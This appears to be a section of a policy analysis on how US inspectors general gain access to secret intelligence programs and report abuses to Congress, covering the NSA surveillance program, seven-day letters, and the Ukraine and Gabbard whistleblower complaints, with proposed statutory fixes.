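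There is a reasonable case for letting an agency head prohibit an inquiry. An inquiry gives more people access, and in the middle of an operation each new person may endanger an agent's life. That risk justifies a postponement better than a permanent ban, so a drafter could make each prohibition lapse after a few months unless the agency head renews it with a new notice.

The larger weakness is that officials can stop an IG without issuing a formal prohibition. A prohibition brings the matter to the committees within a week, so an agency head who wants to avoid attention will delay instead. A statute can narrow this gap by treating any access request unanswered after a fixed period, such as 30 days, as a prohibition that the agency head must explain to Congress.

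### The warrantless surveillance program, 2001 to 2009

President Bush authorized the NSA's secret program on October 4, 2001, and renewed it about every 45 days. The NSA intercepted some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant and collected records of calls and e-mails in bulk. The White House decided who outside the operation could know about it.

The White House did not let the NSA read in its own IG until August 2002, ten months after the program began. A draft history that the IG's office later wrote for the 2009 review, and that leaked in 2013, gives three explanations. The NSA's general counsel recalled that the President would not allow an earlier briefing. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, thought a briefing had seemed inappropriate while nobody knew how long the program would last. Joel Brenner, the IG who was eventually read in, pointed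 out that he had taken the job only in April 2002, and that officials may have been reluctant to clear a new or acting IG. Hayden's explanation is the most troubling for someone drafting legislation, because an agency can call almost any new program temporary.

Brenner still could not see everything once he was on the list. According to the journalist Barton Gellman, late in 2003 Brenner and the agency's acting general counsel asked for the Justice Department's legal opinion on the program, and David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, refused. Without the opinion, an IG could check whether analysts followed the program's rules but could hardly judge whether the rules were lawful.

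In November 2006, the Justice Department's IG, Glenn Fine, announced a review of his department's part in the program, after the White House had agreed to clearances for his staff. The program was then five years old, and the press had exposed it almost a year before. Earlier in 2006, the President had refused clearances to the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which examines the conduct of its lawyers, halting that office's inquiry for more than a year.

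The five IGs' joint report, published in July 2009, criticized how few Justice Department lawyers the White House had read into the program. One of them, John Yoo, wrote the first legal opinions alone, and his immediate superior did not know the program existed. The Justice Department's IG found it inappropriate to have relied on one lawyer and concluded that the secrecy had harmed the quality of the legal work. Yoo, Addington and former Attorney General John Ashcroft declined to be interviewed, and the IGs had no power to compel them.

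It is hard to say how much an earlier briefing for the IGs would have changed. Brenner's office knew of the program for more than three years before the press did, and the program continued. But the largest internal correction came in March 2004, after two newly read-in Justice Department lawyers had found the original legal analysis faulty and the department declined to certify the program. The lawyers' access to the legal reasoning made a difference, and Brenner had been refused that access.

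### The Justice Department dispute and the 2016 act

The next dispute was over records that everyone knew existed. Until 2010 the FBI had routinely given the Justice Department's IG the grand jury testimony, wiretap material and credit reports in its files. That year the FBI's lawyers began to argue that the separate laws protecting these records overrode the IG's general right of access. The Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General then gave permission one review at a time. The IG eventually got most of the material, but after delays and only because the leaders of the department under review agreed. The affected reviews included one of how the department had detained material witnesses.

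Michael Horowitz, who became the IG in 2012, took the dispute to Congress, and in August 2014, 47 IGs signed a letter complaining of such obstacles. The next spending law barred the department from using its money to deny records to its IG. In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that the protective laws allowed disclosure to the IG in many but not all circumstances.

The FBI's position had some basis, because Congress had strictly limited who may see wiretap and grand jury material, and the 1978 Act did not clearly exempt IGs from those limits. Congress settled the matter with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, signed by President Obama in December 2016, which added the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law" to what is now section 406, along with the exception for statutes that name the IG. Grand jury material remained a partial exception, because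 IGs outside the Justice Department must ask the Attorney General for it.

The Act helps less in secret agencies than in ordinary ones. It amended the 1978 statute but not the separate laws on the IC IG and the CIA's IG, so an intelligence agency's lawyers could still try the FBI's old argument on either of them. In the Defense Department, section 408 still applies because the Act makes an exception for laws that name the IG and limit access. Six years passed between the FBI's first objections and the new law, even though the IG knew which files were missing and could complain about them in public hearings. Both are harder for an IG who is shut out of a compartment.

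### The 2026 findings on access

In an unusually frank statement on access in the IC IG's spring 2026 report, published that May, Fox's office disclosed the "substantive delays" and explained why it expects more. The office has no technical access of its own to most records that the intelligence agencies hold outside the DNI's office. To get a file, it must often ask a component of the agency that may be "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the inquiry, which the office says creates opportunities for concealment or obstruction.

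Suppose an employee complains that the head of a collection office is misusing a database. The IC IG asks the agency for the search logs, and the request goes to the people who run the database, who work for that official. They choose which logs to send and when, and the official learns of the inquiry on the first day. None of this violates a right of "direct access," because nobody has refused the request.

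Fox's office did not claim that anyone had concealed evidence, and the public version of its report gives no examples, lengths of delay or agency names. The office was also partly asking for money. It argued that secure systems for direct access need development and funding, and that without them "intentional or unintentional delays" would probably continue to impair its work, including its handling of urgent concerns. Even so, the committees should read the passage as a warning, because it appears in the part of the report where the law requires the IC IG to certify full and direct access, and the public text contains no plain certification.

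Other steps in the report are useful but smaller. The office sponsored badges for 41 people from partner agencies, which let them into buildings but don't give them access to databases. It has also planned an evaluation of how well other departments' oversight offices can access and protect classified information.

Direct accounts would create a security risk, because an account that opened the files of all 18 elements would be a valuable target for a foreign spy and a temptation to a disloyal employee. The usual precautions apply, such as separate accounts for each agency and a log of every search. The agency's counterintelligence staff can monitor that log, but managers of the program under review should not be able to read it, because it would show them what the IG is looking for.

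### A checklist for judging whether access is real

A committee's staff can put these questions to an IG in a closed session, and a drafter can turn most of them into clauses.

- **Does the IG have the whole list?** The IG should be able to search the register of programs without asking a program's staff, and should compare it with the secret budget at least once a year. Ask separately about waived programs.
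- Who can refuse to read in the IG, and has anyone done so? If the answer is the program's manager, the access isn't independent. Ask for the date on which each major program began and the date on which the IG entered it.
- How many auditors and investigators are read in besides the IG? One person with access cannot audit a large program, and cannot discuss it with counsel who is not cleared.
- Can the staff log in to the program's systems themselves? If they depend on others to search, find out whom those people work for.
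- What was the longest wait for a document in the past year? An IG who keeps a dated log of requests can answer at once, and the log will show delays that nobody ever called a refusal.
- Has the IG read the legal opinions on which the program relies? In a program like the NSA's, these matter as much as the operational files.
- Does the right of access override other confidentiality laws in so many words? Section 406 does this for most IGs, and section 3033 does not.
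- Has anyone asked the IG, orally or in writing, to postpone or narrow an inquiry? An informal request of this kind can have the effect of a prohibition without the notice to Congress.
- Is the latest certificate of access unqualified? If it isn't, read the classified version before relying on any other finding in the report.

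## Sending a seven-day letter

An IG who finds a serious abuse in a secret program can inform Congress before the next semiannual report, which may be months away. Section 5(d) of the 1978 Act, now section 405(e) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, requires an IG who becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in an agency's programs to report them to the agency head immediately. The head must send this report, usually called a seven-day letter, to Congress within seven calendar days and may attach comments.

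The Congressional Research Service finds the same duty in the laws that govern the CIA's IG and the IC IG. Only the IGs of the Capitol Police and GAO, both in the legislative branch, lack an explicit duty of this kind.

### From the finding to the committees

The law does not define "particularly serious or flagrant." A problem need only be one or the other, so a small abuse that officials commit openly can qualify. The IG alone decides whether a problem qualifies. The duty to report begins when the IG "becomes aware" of the problem, which can happen long before an investigation ends.

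Paul Light, a scholar of government reform, wanted Congress to clarify when a letter is merited. He said in Government Executive's *Lawmaker seeks more frequent alerts from inspectors general* (2012) that a letter could cover a major breach in an agency's operations but could not reveal the nature of an investigation that might lead to criminal charges. Section 405 is less restrictive. It does not authorize IGs to publish details of an open criminal investigation unless they are already in a public record, but it also provides that nothing in the IG law authorizes anyone to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department, however, advised in 1989 that IGs should normally refuse to give Congress such details, so a careful IG will describe the problem and leave out the evidence.

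The IG's office writes the letter, and the agency head writes only the comments. The Congressional Research Service describes the head's duty as sending the letter "unaltered." Section 405(e) does not use that word, although a head who cut a paragraph would not really be sending the IG's report. A new statute should include the word. The IG's office may not give Congress information that identifies a whistleblower unless that person consents.

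An ordinary IG's letter goes to the "appropriate" committees of Congress, usually those that oversee the agency. Letters from the CIA's IG and the IC IG go to the intelligence committees. As with the IC IG's semiannual report, any part about a department also goes to the committees that oversee that department.

Section 405 has no separate procedure for a classified letter. Under its clause on withholding, the IG law itself cannot justify keeping information from Congress, but other laws still apply. If the letter concerns a special access program that the Secretary of Defense has waived from normal reporting, the Secretary could argue that only the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees may read it. In 2012 Representative Darrell Issa, chair of the House oversight committee, asked IGs to follow a similar arrangement in serious national security cases by notifying committee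 chairs and ranking members. A drafter could settle the matter in advance by naming the legislators and cleared staff who receive a letter about a restricted program.

### The EPA letter of 2019

In October 2019 Charles Sheehan, the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sent a letter about one man. Ryan Jackson, chief of staff to the agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, had refused to cooperate with an audit and with a separate investigation, according to the letter from the EPA Office of Inspector General (2019). The dispute ran as follows:

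- **October 3.** In an interview, Jackson declined to tell investigators where he had got the remarks of a scientist named Swackhamer, Roll Call (2019) reported.
- **October 21.** After several more requests, Jackson refused to answer the auditors' single question and offered the investigators only written answers. He wrote that he would not "point fingers" and added, "Welcome to Washington."
- **October 24.** Sheehan sent Wheeler a draft of the letter and asked for Jackson's full cooperation by October 28, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's own timeline.
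- **October 29.** The deadline had passed, and Sheehan sent the final letter.
- **November 5.** Wheeler forwarded it to the chairs and ranking members of several House and Senate committees, on the last day the law allowed. The papers that EPA released with it include an opinion by the agency's general counsel and a letter in which Jackson gave his own account.
- **November 6.** The IG's office published the letter, and it answered the general counsel's opinion a day later.
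- **December 13.** Committee chairs wrote to Wheeler that he had to make his employees cooperate. They had first learned of the problem from the seven-day letter, according to the House Oversight Committee (2019).

The agency did not force Jackson to cooperate, but Sheehan told committee leaders on January 16, 2020, that he had "reengaged" after the letter. The two sides spent about a month discussing conditions. E&E News' *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down* reported that Sheehan described both refusals as resolved.

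The letter seems to have worked, though slowly. It is hard to know how much of the pressure came from the committees rather than the press, which had the full text within a day of Congress receiving it. An IG in a secret agency could have relied only on the committees for pressure. The case also shows that an agency head can answer a letter without changing its text. Wheeler used the seven days to collect a legal opinion and a rebuttal, so the committees received the accusation and the defense together. They needed both, but Sheehan could respond to the defense only after the committees had received it.

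### How often inspectors general send one

GAO has collected three counts.

| Period | IGs who answered | Seven-day letters |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990, from a 1986 survey updated in 1989 | Not stated | 10, from seven IGs |
| January 1990 to April 1998 | 56 of 57 | None |
| October 2007 to September 2010 | 62 | 1 |

The first two come from GAO's *Inspectors General* (1999) and the third from GAO's *Inspectors General* (2011). All three rely on what IGs reported about themselves, and they leave out the offices that matter most for secret programs. The CIA's IG was the only one who did not answer the 1998 questionnaire, and the 2011 survey covered only IGs under the 1978 Act, which excludes the CIA's IG and the intelligence community's. Those two offices may have sent letters more often than the table suggests, or never.

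In the single letter in the third count, sent on May 6, 2009, an IG objected to the acting head of an agency about the terms of its settlement with a grantee. The acting head passed the letter to the chairmen of numerous committees on May 12, a day before the deadline. GAO does not name the agency and reports only that members of Congress took an interest and that the President resolved the issues. The details match the case of Gerald Walpin, IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, who had objected to a settlement with a charity in Sacramento. President Obama removed Walpin the following month, saying that he no longer had full confidence in him. The removal may have had other causes, but it is unlikely to have encouraged other IGs.

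### Why inspectors general prefer the threat

Most IGs consider the letter a last resort. In GAO's 1998 survey, 12 of the 22 presidentially appointed IGs who gave an opinion called it useful to a great or very great extent, as did 20 of the 24 appointed by agency heads. None of them had sent one in the previous eight years. Three wrote that threatening to send a letter gets immediate results, and another had made the threat twice and got what the office wanted both times.

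The threat of a seven-day letter lets an agency head fix the problem before any committee asks about it, and lets the IG get the documents or the correction without a public fight with people whose cooperation the office will need later. Sheehan tried this with his draft of October 24, but it failed.

Supporters of the present practice argue that the letters are rare because the threat of one is strong. GAO came to a milder conclusion in 2011, that agencies generally resolve issues before an IG needs to write. Calvin Scovel, the Department of Transportation's IG, gave a second reason in a reply to Issa (DOT Office of Inspector General 2012), which was that his office kept Congress informed in other ways. He had sent no letters since January 2009, but his office had provided testimony or statements for 31 congressional hearings in that time. It also sent committee staff a monthly report, briefed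 them on new problems and spoke to them by phone. Scovel knew of no particularly serious problem at the department that had gone unreported to Congress.

Issa thought the seven-day letter had fallen into disuse. In August 2012 he wrote to 73 IGs that using it as leverage leaves Congress uninformed, according to Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012). His example was the General Services Administration, which spent about $800,000 on a conference in Las Vegas in October 2010. Before the story became public in April 2012, the agency's IG, Brian Miller, had been investigating for nearly a year, and its leaders knew. Issa's reading of the law would end the practice of quietly threatening to send a letter. Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012) reported that he said at a hearing that May that IGs must also tell Congress "in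 due course" anything they tell an agency head because it is significant.

Donald Kettl, then dean of the public policy school at the University of Maryland, objected that investigators first need to examine allegations quietly. If every unproven allegation went to Congress, he warned, people would make allegations simply to embarrass an agency. This is a good reason to delay a letter about a suspicion, but a poor one for withholding a letter about a problem that the IG has already confirmed and the agency has promised to fix.

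The number of letters cannot settle the argument, because it would be near zero whether the threat of a letter works or has been forgotten. A committee would need to know how often IGs threatened to write, about what, and whether the agency then corrected the problem. GAO's survey collected only a few anonymous remarks on this, which GAO could not follow up. The text of the law supports Issa's position, since it requires a report "immediately" and makes no exception for a problem that the agency head agrees to fix.

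Scovel's defense is convincing for a transportation department, where the committees would probably have heard of a serious problem some other way. It is much weaker for a secret agency, where the IG cannot describe a compartmented program at an open hearing or in a monthly bulletin. The threat of a letter is also less effective there because a letter would bring no press coverage, though it still has some force because the intelligence committees influence the agency's budget. A long record without letters should therefore worry a committee more at a secret agency than at an ordinary department. A drafter could make the record easier to judge by requiring the IG to list, in the classified semiannual report, every draft letter the office showed to the agency head and what happened next.

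### When the letter does not arrive or nobody acts on it

Section 405 sets no penalty for an agency head who holds a letter past the seventh day. But an ordinary IG's recommendations go straight to the committees, so if a seven-day letter contains a recommendation, the committees should get a copy even if the head does nothing. The IG must also describe any interference by the agency in the next semiannual report, though that may be months away.

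The rule on recommendations does not bind the CIA's IG or the IC IG. Their remedy is to report an unresolved dispute with the agency head directly to the intelligence committees. Two clauses in a new statute would close the gap. The first would have the IG tell the committees about the letter on the day it goes to the head, without describing its contents. The second would have the IG deliver the letter to the committees personally if the head had not done so by the eighth day.

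An IG who never sends a letter is harder to deal with. The usual worry is that acting IGs may stay silent because they want the permanent post or fear losing the temporary one, although Sheehan was an acting IG when he wrote to Wheeler. Nobody can order an IG to find a problem "particularly serious." If the silence amounts to misconduct, a complaint can go to the Integrity Committee of the IGs' council. The committee consists of four IGs, an FBI representative and the head of the Office of Government Ethics. In 2026 GAO reviewed five of the committee's investigations and found that they had taken between 427 and 1,246 days, although the legal limit is 150.

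In 2022, Congress added a seven-day rule for the IGs' own offices. If the Integrity Committee's chair learns of particularly serious or flagrant problems in an IG's office, the chair must report them immediately to that IG, who has seven days to pass the report to the President, the committees and the agency head. The rule helps when an IG's office is corrupt, but it probably does not apply when an IG has examined an abuse and judged it minor. Informing Congress is then left to the employee who reported the abuse. In the intelligence agencies, that employee may be able to take an urgent concern to Congress after a 14-day review by the IG.

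The law provides no remedy when a committee receives a letter and does nothing. The best protection is to have several readers with different interests. Wheeler wrote to both the chairs and the ranking members in 2019, whereas GAO mentions only chairmen in the 2009 case. Section 405 leaves the choice open. A statute for a secret agency should name the chair and ranking member of at least two committees, and let any one of these members require the agency head to answer the letter in a closed session within a fixed time.

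## Passing an employee's urgent concern to Congress

An IG sends a seven-day letter only if the IG thinks a problem is serious enough. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave the employee who found the problem a separate procedure, which begins with a complaint to an IG. If the IG finds the complaint urgent and credible, the agency head must pass it to the intelligence committees. If the IG does not, the employee may go to the committees directly, but only after the agency head has explained how to do so securely.

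Congress wrote this procedure into the laws on the existing IGs and copied it into section 3033 in 2010. A parallel version in title 5 of the U.S. Code covers employees who report to other IGs.

### Who may file, and about what

Under section 3033, employees of the intelligence agencies, people assigned to them, and their contractors' employees may file an urgent concern complaint. In December 2024 Congress added former employees, if the complaint concerns their time in the job. Whoever files must intend to report to Congress. Otherwise the complaint goes into the ordinary hotline system, where the IG may investigate it but has no deadline.

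The U.S. Code defines an urgent concern as any of the following:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security, and a difference of opinion about public policy does not count.
- A false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a willful decision to withhold such a fact from Congress.
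- Reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

The clause on withholding facts may be the most useful in a secret program because it applies even if the program itself is legal. An employee who knows that the committees received a false description of a program does not have to show that the program broke any other law.

### Three deadlines and one missing deadline

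A complaint that the IG believes should reach the committees within 21 days:

1. The employee gives the IG a written complaint and confirms the intention to report it to Congress. The IG must help with the writing, and must write down a spoken complaint if the employee can't submit a written one.
2. Within 14 calendar days of that confirmation, the IG decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends it to the DNI with the decision.
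3. Within 7 calendar days of receiving it, the DNI forwards everything to the intelligence committees and may add comments.

The IG must also tell the employee about each action within three days. Until December 2024, the 14 days began when the IG received the complaint. Under the current rule, the IG's office can delay the start by being slow to ask the employee for confirmation.

If the IG does not find the complaint credible, or sends the DNI an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first give the DNI, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees, and then get and follow the DNI's directions for contacting them securely. The law sets no deadline for these directions, so a DNI can block this route by not answering, even when the complaint is about the DNI. Courts may not review any action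 the DNI or the IG takes under this procedure.

Since 2014, a person who has filed a complaint may, without anyone's approval, tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that they filed it and when. The person may not describe the complaint's contents, but the committee then knows which complaint to ask for.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) adds a step that the statute does not spell out. A flowchart in its 2026 semiannual report shows that the office first decides whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern. If it does not, the procedure ends. If it does, the office assesses whether the complaint is credible, and the chart shows a direct route to the committees only from this stage. An employee whose complaint the IG finds urgent but not credible can therefore still take its substance to Congress, while an employee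 whose complaint the IG finds not urgent can tell Congress only that it exists.

### Protection against reprisal

Despite its name, the 1998 Act mainly created a channel to Congress, and most of employees' protection comes from other rules. Section 3033 repeats the 1978 Act's rules against reprisal and revealing an employee's name, but it also lets the IC IG give the name to a Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute. Separate laws prohibit retaliating through personnel decisions or by taking away a security clearance, which usually ends a career in intelligence.

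An employee who alleges reprisal must first use their agency's complaint process. If that fails, they can ask the IC IG for an external review panel, which examines whether the agency's decision was clearly wrong. The office received five such requests in the six months to March 2026, closed three, and was still evaluating 28. At that rate, clearing the 28 would take more than four years.

The office also finished six reprisal investigations in those months. It found partial support for one allegation and none for the other five. Two of those five came from CIA employees who said they had faced reprisals for, among other things, using the urgent concern procedure. Judging by the case numbers, four of the six investigations dated from 2023. Even if all the outcomes are correct, an employee deciding whether to complain would have to expect to wait years for a ruling on a reprisal.

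### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call between President Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The employee had not heard the call, but White House officials had said that Trump pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter.

Michael Atkinson, then the IC IG, used the full 14 days. He noted signs that the complainant might be politically biased in favor of a rival candidate, but found that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern. Federal law forbids anyone to solicit campaign contributions from foreigners, and Atkinson thought an official who sought such help might also be exposed to pressure from foreign intelligence services. He saw a link to intelligence activity because the DNI heads the agencies that protect the country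 against foreign interference in elections.

Atkinson sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, on August 26, so Maguire had until September 2 to forward it. He did not. The DNI's general counsel had asked the Justice Department whether the law required it, and the answer came on September 3 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). Its argument runs as follows:

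1. As the law then stood, an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI.
2. In the National Security Act and in a long-standing executive order, intelligence activities are things that the intelligence agencies do.
3. The President is not a member of the intelligence community, and a diplomatic phone call is not one of its operations. The complaint therefore fell outside the definition, even if the DNI has some responsibility for preventing election interference.
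4. Each step of the procedure depends on there being an urgent concern. Without one, the DNI has no duty to forward anything.
5. The proper course for an allegation of crime is a referral to the Justice Department, which had already received this one.

The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of "intelligence activity" is plausible, and Atkinson's link between the call and the DNI's work was rather thin. The opinion's fourth step is weaker. The law did not specify who decides whether a complaint meets the definition, and the opinion in effect let the DNI overrule the IG on the advice of the President's own lawyers. Referring the allegation to the Justice Department instead, as the opinion proposed, was also awkward because, according to the complaint, Trump had wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet Attorney General William Barr, who headed that department.

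The opinion said that the DNI did not have to forward the complaint, but it did not forbid him to. Atkinson told the House intelligence committee on September 9 that the complaint existed, and he disputed the opinion in a letter on September 17. Congress had the complaint by September 25, when the Justice Department published an unclassified version of its opinion, according to Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received* (2019). Congress therefore received the complaint no more than 44 days after the employee filed it. The House impeached Trump over the call, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later.

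In October 2019, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency wrote that the opinion had effectively overruled Atkinson and could discourage whistleblowers, and asked the Justice Department to withdraw or modify it. Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019) reported that the council also thought the opinion undermined the IC IG's independence. The Office of Legal Counsel replied on October 25 that its conclusion followed from the plain language of the statute.

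### The dispute over second-hand evidence

The quarrel resumed in April 2026, when DNI Tulsi Gabbard's office (ODNI) released Atkinson's investigative files and accused him of using the procedure as a political weapon. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), he interviewed only four people, two of them character references and none with first-hand knowledge of the call. ODNI said he knew that a record of the call existed but never asked for it. It also said that the employee had concealed an earlier contact with the House committee's Democratic staff, and that the Justice Department had later found no campaign finance violation.

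The main charge fails under the text of the law. An IG has 14 days to decide whether a complaint "appears credible," and nothing in section 3033 requires the employee to have witnessed the events. Atkinson testified, as quoted in ODNI's release, that he had not investigated whether the alleged actions took place. Although the complaint was second-hand, its central allegation held up and it was largely accurate about the call. Trump asked Zelenskyy for a "favor," which was to announce an investigation of Democrats including Biden (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*).

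The criticism about the missing record is stronger. Atkinson probably had no right to demand it, because the IC IG has access to the DNI's programs but not to the White House, but he could have asked. It is fair to criticize the employee's candor for not mentioning the committee staff, but that omission doesn't affect what Trump said.

### Congress gives the decision to the inspector general

Congress answered the 2019 opinion with two amendments. The notes in the U.S. Code date them to March and December 2022:

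- The March amendment states that, within the executive branch, the IC IG has "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is a matter of urgent concern. A matching clause in title 5 gives the same authority to any other IG who receives such a complaint.
- The December amendment removed the words that tied an urgent concern to the DNI's own responsibilities and to classified information. Any intelligence activity of the federal government now counts if it is a matter of national security.

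If the Ukraine complaint arrived today, the DNI could not withhold it by arguing that the IG had misread the definition of an urgent concern. But the definition still requires an intelligence activity, so a cautious IG could end the matter alone by adopting the Justice Department's view of presidential phone calls. The amendments also do not resolve a constitutional objection. In a footnote, the 2019 opinion cited the department's earlier concerns about laws that require subordinate officials to disclose classified information to Congress. Those concerns resemble Harmon's 1977 argument.

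The IG's sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern protects employees from the agency head but not from the IG. If the IG wrongly finds that a complaint doesn't qualify, nobody else in the executive branch can correct the mistake, and no court may review it.

### The complaint about DNI Gabbard

In 2025 an employee used the procedure to complain about the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard. The employee alleged that distribution of a highly classified intelligence report was restricted for political purposes, and that an agency's general counsel, also for political purposes, had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* summarized press reports that the intelligence came from an intercepted call between two foreign intelligence figures about a person close to Trump. According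 to those reports, Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told NSA not to publish the report. Nextgov/FCW could not verify these accounts, and Gabbard's office said that all her actions were lawful.

The dates come mainly from two letters. Christopher Fox, the current IC IG and a former aide in Gabbard's office, wrote to Congress on February 2, 2026. The employee's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid (2026) wrote to ODNI nine days later.

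- **Mid-April 2025.** The employee filed a one-page complaint, which the lawyers say contained no compartmented information.
- **May 21.** The employee completed the filing with the classified evidence. The IC IG's office treats this as the filing date.
- **June 4.** Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, decided on the 14th day. The allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible.
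- **June 6.** The employee gave notice of the plan to contact the committees, and Johnson's office asked ODNI's acting general counsel for the DNI's security guidance. It repeated the request at least monthly.
- **June 9.** After receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the one about the unreported crime.
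- **October 17.** Fox, sworn in the day before, received a briefing on the complaint.
- **December 4.** Fox raised the guidance with Gabbard in person.
- **January 30, 2026.** Gabbard gave final approval for Fox to send the complaint to Congress.
- **February 2.** Members of the Gang of Eight began to read it.

The 21-day schedule, counted from May 21, would have ended on June 11. Here is how the two disputed complaints compare with it:

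| Step | Legal limit | Ukraine complaint, 2019 | Gabbard complaint, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG judges credibility | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| DNI forwards a credible complaint | 7 days | Up to 30 days | Did not apply, since the IG had not found it credible |
| DNI gives guidance for direct contact | None | Not needed | Still missing 263 days after the request |
| Complaint reaches Congress | 21 days | Up to 44 days | 257 days, and then only to the Gang of Eight |

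#### Was the complaint credible?

Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and said the IG had found it not credible. It pointed out that Johnson took office under President Biden and that Gabbard had not chosen her. Fox agreed with Johnson about the restricted report. In his letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026), he wrote that the employee could not have known why distribution was limited and was only speculating. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees also rejected the complaint after it reached Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said he would keep looking into it, according to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*.

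The finding against the complaint is narrower than Gabbard's office suggested, because no IG had determined whether the allegation about the unreported crime was credible. The lawyers also say that nobody told their client about Johnson's June 9 finding until Fox's letter appeared, although the law requires notice within three days. They do not know what the new evidence was.

The employee had a right to reach the committees even if the IG did not find the complaint credible, since the direct route exists for such complaints. Fox acknowledged this. According to the Associated Press (2026), he also wrote that he would probably not have found the matter urgent himself but respected his predecessor's decision. If Fox had been in office in May 2025, the procedure would probably have ended with a finding that the matter was not urgent.

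#### Why it took eight months

ODNI denies any improper delay, saying that its lawyers had to review an unusually sensitive complaint and that the government shut down in October. Fox also cited the change of IGs as a reason for the delay. He said the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and that the agency that produced it would normally share it only in oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. Gabbard told him on December 4 that the former acting general counsel had never mentioned the request for guidance. ODNI's current general counsel, Jack Dever, blamed the employee for putting highly classified material in the intake form and argued that the law sets no timeline for the guidance.

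The employee's lawyers reply that the form contained nothing compartmented and that the IC IG's investigators had asked for the evidence. They accept that Dever may be technically right about the timeline but conclude from the repeated requests that Gabbard was deliberately obstructing their client. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate committee, said the Gang of Eight had negotiated with her for six months. If so, she knew of the complaint well before December, though perhaps not of the request for guidance.

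The official reasons explain only part of the delay. The shutdown began almost four months after the first request, and Gabbard took another 57 days after the meeting where she says she first heard of the request. Former intelligence officials told NBC News that agencies usually resolve such security questions in days or weeks, according to Newser's *More Emerges on Complaint Against Gabbard*. Fox's letter also suggests that the guidance could have been short, because it describes an existing practice of briefing eight people orally on this kind of intelligence. None of this proves that Gabbard intended to obstruct the complaint. If a general counsel had failed to pass on a message, the result would have been the same for the first six months, and nothing in the law would have exposed the failure.

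#### What Congress received

Fox's office delivered a heavily redacted copy of the complaint by hand. The members could not take notes and had to return it after reading. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, ODNI said it could not provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege. In *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the President had personally claimed the privilege. The employee still had no guidance when Warner and Himes wrote on February 24.

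ODNI considers its duty to notify Congress fulfilled, but the statute gives the employee a right to contact the intelligence committees. Having eight leaders read a redacted document is a poor substitute for letting committee members question its author. Dever argued that the employee could tell Congress only that the complaint existed. He confused the 2014 right to report the fact of a complaint with the older right to submit its contents. The lawyers threatened to sue, but the bar on judicial review would be a serious obstacle. They would have to argue that it covers only actions, not failures to act.

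The IC IG must report unresolved differences with the DNI directly to the committees, and months of unanswered requests for guidance could reasonably have counted as one. Johnson or Fox could therefore have told the committees in the summer or fall of 2025 that the DNI was not answering, without revealing anything secret.

Three clauses in a new statute would prevent this from happening again. The first would give the agency head seven days to tell the employee how to contact the committees securely. The second would let the employee follow instructions from the committees' own security officers if the agency head misses that deadline. The third would require someone else to give the guidance from the start when the complaint concerns the agency head. An agency can reasonably object that committee staff may not know how to protect a particular compartment, but it can meet that objection by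 writing standing instructions for its most sensitive material before anyone complains.

### Seven complaints in six months

The IC IG's office received seven urgent concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026. By the end of March it had found none of them urgent and had sent none to the DNI or the committees. One was still open. The public report explains the other six:

| Allegation | Outcome | Reason |
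|---|---|---|
| A former intelligence employee told a subordinate to collect intelligence on "US persons," a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they are | Not urgent | No collection took place, witnesses contradicted the complainant, and no records supported the claim |
| Employees abused their authority | Not urgent | The complainant lacked first-hand knowledge of the officials' intent and relied mostly on speculation |
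| An agency mishandled a discrimination complaint | Not urgent | It was a personal employment grievance and not about an intelligence activity |
| A contractor sold products based on top secret information to foreign militaries | No standing | The complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community |
| An officer wrongly refused a request for an external review panel | No standing | The report gives no further reason |
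| An employee misused intelligence functions | Withdrawn | The complainant no longer intended to report to Congress |

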